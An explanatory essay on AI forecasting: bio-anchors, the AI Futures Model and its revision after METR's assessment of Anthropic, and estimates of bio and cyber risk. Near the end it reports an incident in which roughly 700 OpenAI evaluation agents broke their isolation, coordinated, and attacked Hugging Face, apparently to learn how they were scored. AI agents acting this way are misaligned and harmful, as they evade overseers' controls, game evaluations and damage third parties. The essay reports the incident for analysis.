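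There is little evidence on the anchors themselves. The lifetime anchor has failed, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training at more than ten times the anchor's 10²⁴ operations and the result was not transformative. Cotra had expected this and gave the low estimates less weight in advance. Alexander thinks METR's results also rule out the shortest horizon, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds. But this confuses the two kinds of horizon, since a model can learn from one-word examples and still do tasks that take people hours.

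Alexander also found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the human brain anchor with a medium horizon hardly changes Cotra's dates. This counters the criticism that the stranger anchors distorted her result, but it doesn't show that the brain is the right comparison, and no one will know how much computation transformative AI takes until someone builds it.

### Why a wide distribution did not protect the forecast

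Cotra's range of dates for advanced AI was very wide, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2031 and about a 20% chance that it would arrive after 2100. She still gave less than a 10% chance to the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

G accounted for nearly all of the width. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for the rates at which computation became cheaper and algorithms improved. In the formula for the probability of each date, the requirement has a distribution, but C(t) is one fixed curve. Cotra did publish conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast and let readers change the inputs, but neither step put the uncertainty about growth into the headline probabilities.

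An invented example shows how much uncertainty about the growth rate can matter. A forecaster estimates the gap at ten orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of two (a factor of a hundred either way), and fixes growth at 3.6-fold a year. The median wait is then 18 years. If growth is actually 10.7-fold a year, the median wait is 9.7 years, but the forecaster gives the gap only about a 1% chance of closing that soon. If the forecaster also treats the growth rate as uncertain by a factor of two either way, that chance rises to about 10%.

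However, the median stays at 18 years. Allowing for more uncertainty about growth would have made an early date less surprising, but it wouldn't have corrected the wrong median. Adding more anchors would have helped even less, because they widen only G. The smaller errors in Cotra's inputs also all made the forecast later, so they added up instead of cancelling.

A formal test of how much each input affected the dates might have led Cotra to revisit her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weak basis for that estimate without such a test, but mentioned it almost as an aside while arguing that the whole model depended on Moore's law.

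Better evidence could have reduced this uncertainty. In 2020 Cotra knew of only two studies that had tried to systematically measure algorithmic progress, and she examined only one of them in detail. Future spending was harder to research because it depended on decisions companies had not yet made, but it was one of the inputs she got nearly right.

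## The AI Futures Model: simulating AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's largest known error was her guess about how fast algorithms would improve. Davidson's 2023 model instead calculated that rate from the people, computers and AI systems that do the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has since built the best-known successor to Davidson's model.

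The group became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The story follows one of many possible paths, and even its individual details are unlikely. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the story, recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to one detail, the exact goal that the AI ends up with. The group gives its probabilities in the numerical forecasts that accompany the story.

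### The feedback loop

Write A for software efficiency, the factor by which better algorithms multiply training compute. A simple model of research needs two equations:

growth rate of A = R / A^β

R = L^a × K^(1−a)

R is research output, L is labour and K is the compute available for experiments. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. If a is 0.5, ten times as much labour gives only 3.2 times as much research, because the extra workers have no extra compute to test their ideas. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find, so the same research output produces slower growth as A rises.

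In the model, AI speeds up research by raising L. If AI doubles the work that each researcher gets done, L doubles, A grows faster, and the resulting AI systems raise L again.

In this model, a one-off boost to research output speeds up growth in A only temporarily. If AI doubles research output and then never improves as a research assistant, growth in A doubles at first. But because A is rising faster, new ideas get harder to find sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. Growth stays faster only if the boost keeps increasing.

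The AI Futures Model divides researchers' work into coding and research taste. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth. In the model, the best human researchers have about 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

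### When does each doubling come faster than the last?

Suppose that AI does all the research and that compute for experiments stays fixed. Suppose also that each doubling of A multiplies AI's labour by 2^m, so that L is proportional to A^m. Putting this into the equations gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(am) / A^β = A^(am − β)

The time A needs to double is inversely proportional to its growth rate, so each doubling takes

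2^(β − am)

times as long as the one before. This is less than 1 only if am is greater than β. In words, progress accelerates if better AI adds to research output faster than ideas get harder to find.

Small differences in β matter a lot near the boundary. When a = 0.5, m = 1 and the first doubling takes six months, a β of 0.4 means each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, and ten doublings take 45 months. If β is 0.6, each takes 107% as long, and ten take 84 months. No one can measure β well enough to be sure which side of 0.5 it is on.

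Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates whether the same condition holds, using the growth of research inputs and the improvement in software that followed. Their r, which equals a/β in the example, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research input. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

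AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies a stricter test of whether AI's boost to research would double faster and faster from improvements in taste alone, without more compute or better coding. With median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is the ratio *AI 2027* assumed. Progress in the full model is faster than this test suggests because compute also grows.

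### From parameters to a distribution of dates

Each simulation begins with METR's trend in time horizons. The forecasters restate the trend in terms of effective compute instead of dates, then guess how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. This gives the effective compute required for an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding. The program then repeats the same steps for each moment in simulated time:

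1. It works out how much of the coding AI can do at the current level of effective compute.
2. It combines coding labour with experiment compute, and multiplies the result by research taste.
3. It uses that research output to raise software efficiency.
4. It multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get the new level of effective compute.

Further milestones come later in the run. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of the company's AI research, which makes its human researchers obsolete. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

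One set of parameters gives one date for each milestone. To get probabilities, the forecasters specify a distribution for every uncertain parameter, and the program repeatedly draws a value from each and runs the simulation. As in a weather ensemble, the share of runs that reach a milestone by a given date is the estimated probability of reaching it by then. Some of the draws are correlated. In runs where coding ability improves quickly, research taste tends to improve quickly too, so runs that reach a milestone early often progress quickly afterwards.

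AI Futures Project mostly varies its model's parameters, whereas a weather service mainly varies the measured starting state. The project admits that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". If the model's equations are right, the spread of its forecasts therefore shows how unsure the forecasters are about the parameters. They can't use past results to correct the spread, as ECMWF does, because no company has yet automated its research.

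Lifland therefore adjusts the output by hand. In December 2025, the model with his parameters gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for possible shortages of training data.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a version that anyone can work out by hand. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

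time to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U_end − 1)/(U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time D of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The evidence for those inputs is thin. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date to May 2029. Starting from 2 but using a doubling time of three and a half months, which the forecasters derived from the staff surveys, would move it to November 2027.

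### Forecasts from April 2025 to August 2026

The model behind *AI 2027* predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a more demanding milestone than an Automated Coder. With median parameters, its forecast was January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. Lifland's own median was 2030.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, including its faster-than-exponential curve. On such a curve, the starting horizon has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. Suppose the horizon is 15 minutes, the next doubling takes four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month in about 28 months. If it started at 15 seconds, which is 60 times shorter, it would take 36 months. On an ordinary exponential, the same change would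 add more than two years.

The forecasters defended the curve and kept it in later versions. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and that the horizon must then be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. That is a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show when or how sharply. Kokotajlo found in December that switching to a plain exponential delayed his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

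AI Futures Project rebuilt the model that month, and the median-parameter date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Little of this shift came from new evidence, with slower growth than expected in METR's 80% horizon accounting for about 0.6 of the five years. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. The old model had assumed that a permanent doubling of research output would permanently double the rate of software improvement, even though ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added another year, as did including experiment compute as an input, which the old model had left out.

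The forecast shifted by five years, mostly because of the forecasters' own corrections, which is a useful measure of how uncertain such a model is. The April 2025 ensemble could not have shown this uncertainty because all its runs used the same faulty equations.

The dates then moved earlier again. The medians for an Automated Coder were:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
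| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's newer measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed that the horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened this to four months, and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

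In August the group added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs, but the same few forecasters set the parameters for all three methods and fed them into the same model. They still disagreed a good deal about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070. All of these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

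### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These forecasts depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up research, which outsiders until recently had to infer from limited evidence. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the speed-up for research engineers had risen from a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output if each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed.

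On 5 November 2026 METR published much better evidence, from an assessment inside the company. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, the volume of code and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 key people. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

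In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions match his own.

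The main public result is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

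This estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Anthropic's own figure, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, had been 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

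In an earlier fit by Anthropic, the index rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the fitted line. A year of ordinary progress plus one such jump comes to 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. By this rough calculation, a single jump of that size could explain nearly half of the extra progress.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The 80% figure is much less trustworthy than the 1.9 figure because it is a judgement about causes and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

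Staff gave a far larger estimate in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considers this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, framing and other faults.

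METR also lists reasons why the acceleration might look larger than it is. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later year look fast. The acceleration could also be larger than it looks, since some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

### What doubled progress implies about researchers

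If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Her argument begins with the fact that progress in effective compute comes from training compute and from software. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so software has to supply all the extra speed. If software's share of the old progress was s, its growth must rise by a factor of

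1 + 1/s

to double the total. That is 3 if software supplied half of the old progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute is unchanged, research output rises with the square root of labour, as in the equation for R with a = 0.5. Making software progress 2 to 3 times faster then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

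That would be enough when the acceleration began. But faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, and the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI must now be multiplying labour about tenfold, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

Tenfold labour here is equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, which is worth more than giving each of them nine colleagues. Cotra notes that her estimate is close to the 12-fold uplift that staff report. But METR's doubts about the polls apply here too, and the squaring step depends on a disputed assumption about compute.

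### Updating the simulations on METR's result

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They infer that AI is currently speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives about the same number. The pace has risen by 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that rise is 0.72, which gives a factor of 1.72.

This was unlikely under their model. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. The group had judged in April that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August that they were moving 70% to 90% as fast. By the new estimate, AI's effect on research is five months ahead of that scenario.

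A 4% event doesn't refute a forecast by itself, but Lifland and colleagues agree that something in the model was wrong. They explored different parameters and changes to the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusion about which would fix it.

They kept the model and its parameter distributions but discarded every run that did not match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also made several simpler forecasts.

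| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match METR's result | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

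All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, provided no one deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

Discarding runs that don't match is a crude form of data assimilation, the step in which a weather service corrects its forecast towards new observations. Discarding them is sensible in principle because, if METR is right, runs in which AI still contributes little to research in November 2026 have been ruled out and their dates shouldn't count.

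But a weather service gives an observation only as much weight as its accuracy deserves, while the filter took 1.7 at face value. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the August model expected a speed-up of 1.2 with a typical error of 0.28, which gives just under 4% to 1.7 or more. Suppose METR's estimate has a typical error of 0.4. The weight on the new evidence is then

0.28² / (0.28² + 0.4²) = 0.33

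and the updated estimate is 1.2 + 0.33 × 0.5, or about 1.4. Someone who decides that the August model was overconfident, and doubles its typical error, should move to about 1.5. Only someone who ignores the model entirely, or considers METR's number perfect, should go all the way to 1.7.

Few runs pass such a filter. Of 1,000 August runs for Kokotajlo, fewer than 40 would have reached 1.7. The later course of these unusual runs depends on the extremes of the parameter distributions, where the forecasters had the least reason to choose one value over another.

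A single observation also fixes the level of the speed-up but not how fast it is rising. When Lifland and colleagues added the requirement that the speed-up be 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast dates moved later, because in the runs that matched only the November value, the speed-up had typically been rising faster than the May figure implies.

A more serious danger is that a wrongly built model can match the evidence for the wrong reasons. Suppose AI has sped up research mainly because help with coding speeds it up more than the equations allow. Filtering can't reveal this; it can only select runs in which something else was high enough to produce the same 1.7, and that mistake carries over into the forecast for 2027.

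There is slight evidence that this has happened. In the typical surviving run, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher. METR's report describes AI mainly as an assistant that can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The two descriptions don't quite contradict each other, since a median researcher may not make such contributions either. But if AI's research taste is lower than that, the surviving runs start too close to full automation, and February 2027 is too early.

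Meteorologists can catch this kind of error because new observations arrive within hours and soon show when a model matched earlier ones by accident. Here, the next observation of similar quality may take months and depends on what Anthropic allows.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

This was an open question in July 2026, when Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on METR's website that models whether the feedback could be strong enough. The main reason for doubt is that researchers need computers to test their ideas. Economists describe this with a more general version of the equation for R:

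R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is close to 0, this behaves like the earlier equation with a = 0.5. As ρ becomes more negative, labour and compute become harder to substitute for each other, and research output runs into a ceiling however much labour AI adds. With compute fixed and R starting at 1:

| ρ | Research output with 10 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.2 | None in practice |
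| −0.155 | 2.9 | 87 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 |

The AI Futures Model uses a median of −0.155, so compute slows the feedback but hardly limits it. At −1, with equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited AI labour could at most double research output without more compute. The equal weights are only for illustration, and a company already short of compute would have a lower ceiling.

METR's result is some evidence against the tightest compute limits, because if AI has made software improve two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute, ρ is unlikely to be as low as −1. Someone who is confident that compute is a tight bottleneck should instead doubt the 80%, or suspect that Anthropic gave its researchers many more computers. METR's statement that compute did not cause the acceleration doesn't rule out the second explanation, because it refers to training compute, which is separate from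 experiment compute. Better research taste is another way to get past the compute limit, because a well-chosen experiment needs no more compute than a poor one.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its view changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident of this. Anthropic redacted the analysis and plans to publish its own account within weeks, including where it stands against the threshold in its safety policy.

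Since November, people have disagreed mostly about how surprising the result was. Zvi changed his views only slightly and thought others should have expected the result, though he reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up factor of just 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's own ratings and projected nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. Most of these arguments use Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

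Another year of index data would help more. If the old rate was 13.6 points a year, the recent rate is about 26. If the recent increase was a single jump, the index would rise by about 14 points between October 2026 and October 2027. It would rise by about 26 again if the boost from AI only just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and by clearly more if the acceleration were self-sustaining. The comparison works only if Anthropic continues at full speed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. If it does, no one will be able to score the forecasts for 2027, because they assume development continues at full speed.

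## Forecasting rare harms: biological and cyber attacks

Even someone who knew exactly when AI could teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus would not know how likely an epidemic was. The beginner also needs access to the AI system and the materials, has to want to cause an epidemic, and has to get past the safeguards. The virus then has to spread. A forecast of harm multiplies all of these:

expected deaths per year = people with the ability and access × share who try × chance of getting past safeguards × chance that the virus spreads × deaths if it does

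Time-horizon trends and simulations of AI research mostly concern the first factor. The other factors add uncertainty that a capability forecast leaves out.

### From ability to harm

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates such a chain for attackers acting alone or in very small groups. In its AI scenario, an extra 10% of people with a science degree become able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps them plan an attack. The brackets show 90% ranges.

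| | Today | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of making a known virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths if the virus spreads | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

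The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because the people AI makes capable are less likely to attack than those who already were. Righetti guesses that about 3 in 10 million laboratory biologists with a doctorate would attempt an attack in a given year, compared with 3 in 100 million science graduates. He doubles the rate for graduates in the AI scenario because a better chance of success might tempt more people.

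A perfect forecast of ability would still leave most of the uncertainty. Today's range for the number of capable people spans a factor of about 18, and the range for the yearly chance of an epidemic spans a factor of 70. If the factors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the squares of their widths on that scale add up:

(log₁₀ 70)² = (log₁₀ 18)² + (width from everything else)²

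This gives 1.36 orders of magnitude for everything else, so knowing exactly how many people were capable would narrow the range for the yearly chance from a factor of 70 to a factor of about 23. Righetti attributes the wide ranges in his results mainly to two things that no test of an AI system measures: how many biologists become radicalized and how deadly the worst epidemics are.

Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's analysis gave slightly lower estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their agreement as reviewers is weaker support than separate studies would be.

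### What experts expected of AI and epidemics

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. This includes epidemics caused by laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

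| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are demanding. Developers would have to keep their models' weights private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders. The first of these conditions doesn't currently hold, because several developers publish the weights of capable models.

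The written test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now 1.5%, but it would be wrong to quote that figure as what experts now believe. When the institute surveyed 77 forecasters some months after the o3 result, their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels were not identical, and some participants may not have known about o3. In conditional forecasts like these, an early pass could also raise the estimate by suggesting that AI was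 progressing quickly in general, even if passing the test did little to help an attacker.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, 2026) directly tested whether AI helps with the physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that stand in for parts of the process of making a virus.

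Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. But the models often gave wrong technical details, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect from the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence on whether they had a modest effect or none.

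Studies of written and digital work have found larger effects. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a result from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks. These results are consistent with the trial, because carrying out a plan takes more than writing a good one.

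Newer models may help more, but developers have published little laboratory evidence about them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the work but didn't carry it out. The company concludes that neither its own model nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help, but a small trial with one large outlier can't establish that. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage in November.

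The 77 forecasters had also predicted the results of the laboratory trial before they saw them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for the share of people who would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
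| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate. Panels have usually underestimated AI's scores on written tests, as with the virology test, but these forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory.

### How long would it take to check a 1.5% risk?

The number of epidemics is a very slow test of these forecasts. Suppose the true yearly risk is 1.5% and a rival forecaster says 0.3%. A year with an epidemic multiplies the odds in favour of 1.5% by 0.015/0.003, or 5. A quiet year multiplies them by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average gain per year is

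0.015 × ln 5 + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.997) = 0.0122

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. Dividing this by 0.0122 gives about 245 years. If 0.3% were the true figure, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take over 400 years on average.

Ten years without such an event would shift the odds only to 1.13 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for centuries, but AI changes within months. Forecasters therefore have to check their forecasts against precursors, which are events that happen often enough to measure. Examples are the results of laboratory trials, the share of suspicious test orders that DNA companies fail to notice, and how often testers get past a model's safeguards.

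A precursor tests only part of the chain of events that leads to a harm, though. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expect about 7% of people with AI to complete the tasks if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. If 25% completed them with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. Such a trial could show within a year that they had underestimated how much AI helps in the laboratory, but it couldn't show whether 0.7% was the right estimate of the outbreak risk.

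### The forecaster's dilemma

Looking back after a disaster for whoever predicted it rewards forecasters who always predict catastrophe and can punish careful ones. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains this problem, which also affected the first comparison of weather models on record heat. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning people about an earthquake that killed 309. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

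Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation in which each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise. A perfect forecaster reports the predictable part, while an "extremist" also knows that part but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Mean squared error | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecaster | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

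The extremist's forecasts are closer than the perfect forecaster's on the largest outcomes because those outcomes usually owe much of their size to unpredictable noise. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecaster's average forecast is 1.33 too low. The extremist's average forecast is 3.17, which is 1.17 too high.

The remedy is to score every forecast, including false alarms. Someone who cares most about extremes can give them more weight, as long as the weighted scoring rule is still proper. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do this for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later proposed one.

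Long quiet periods create the opposite bias, as in Sempere's example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the squared errors add up to 1.00 for a forecaster who always said 0% and 0.98 for one who always said 2%. The 2% forecaster has the worse score for the first 49 years and ends up only slightly ahead.

A good warning can also prevent the harm it predicts and so appear wrong. Sempere points out that asking how likely the harm is if no one acts doesn't solve this, because no one can check the answer once people have acted.

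### Cyber attacks: the trend and the surprise

Measurements of AI's cyber abilities arrive much faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

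AISI also tests models in simulated computer networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and three with a rate from 7% to 65%. The tests start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't measure whether a model can gain that access itself.

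In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them.

The technical ability was foreseeable from AISI's results, since models had already completed long attacks on simulated networks. But those results measured what a model could do when a tester assigned it an attack, not how likely agents were to choose a real company as a target, work together against it and get past the barriers around the evaluation. A forecaster who considered only human attackers would have missed this route to harm, however good their estimate of AI's abilities was.

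### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts, see no dangerous behaviour, and release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to estimate how the model will behave on the larger number of prompts.

They use the fact that the same prompt can get different answers. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the behaviour, instead of only recording whether it did so once. If users send n prompts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

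1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one bad answer. But most of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective prompts, and a small test probably won't include the worst of them.

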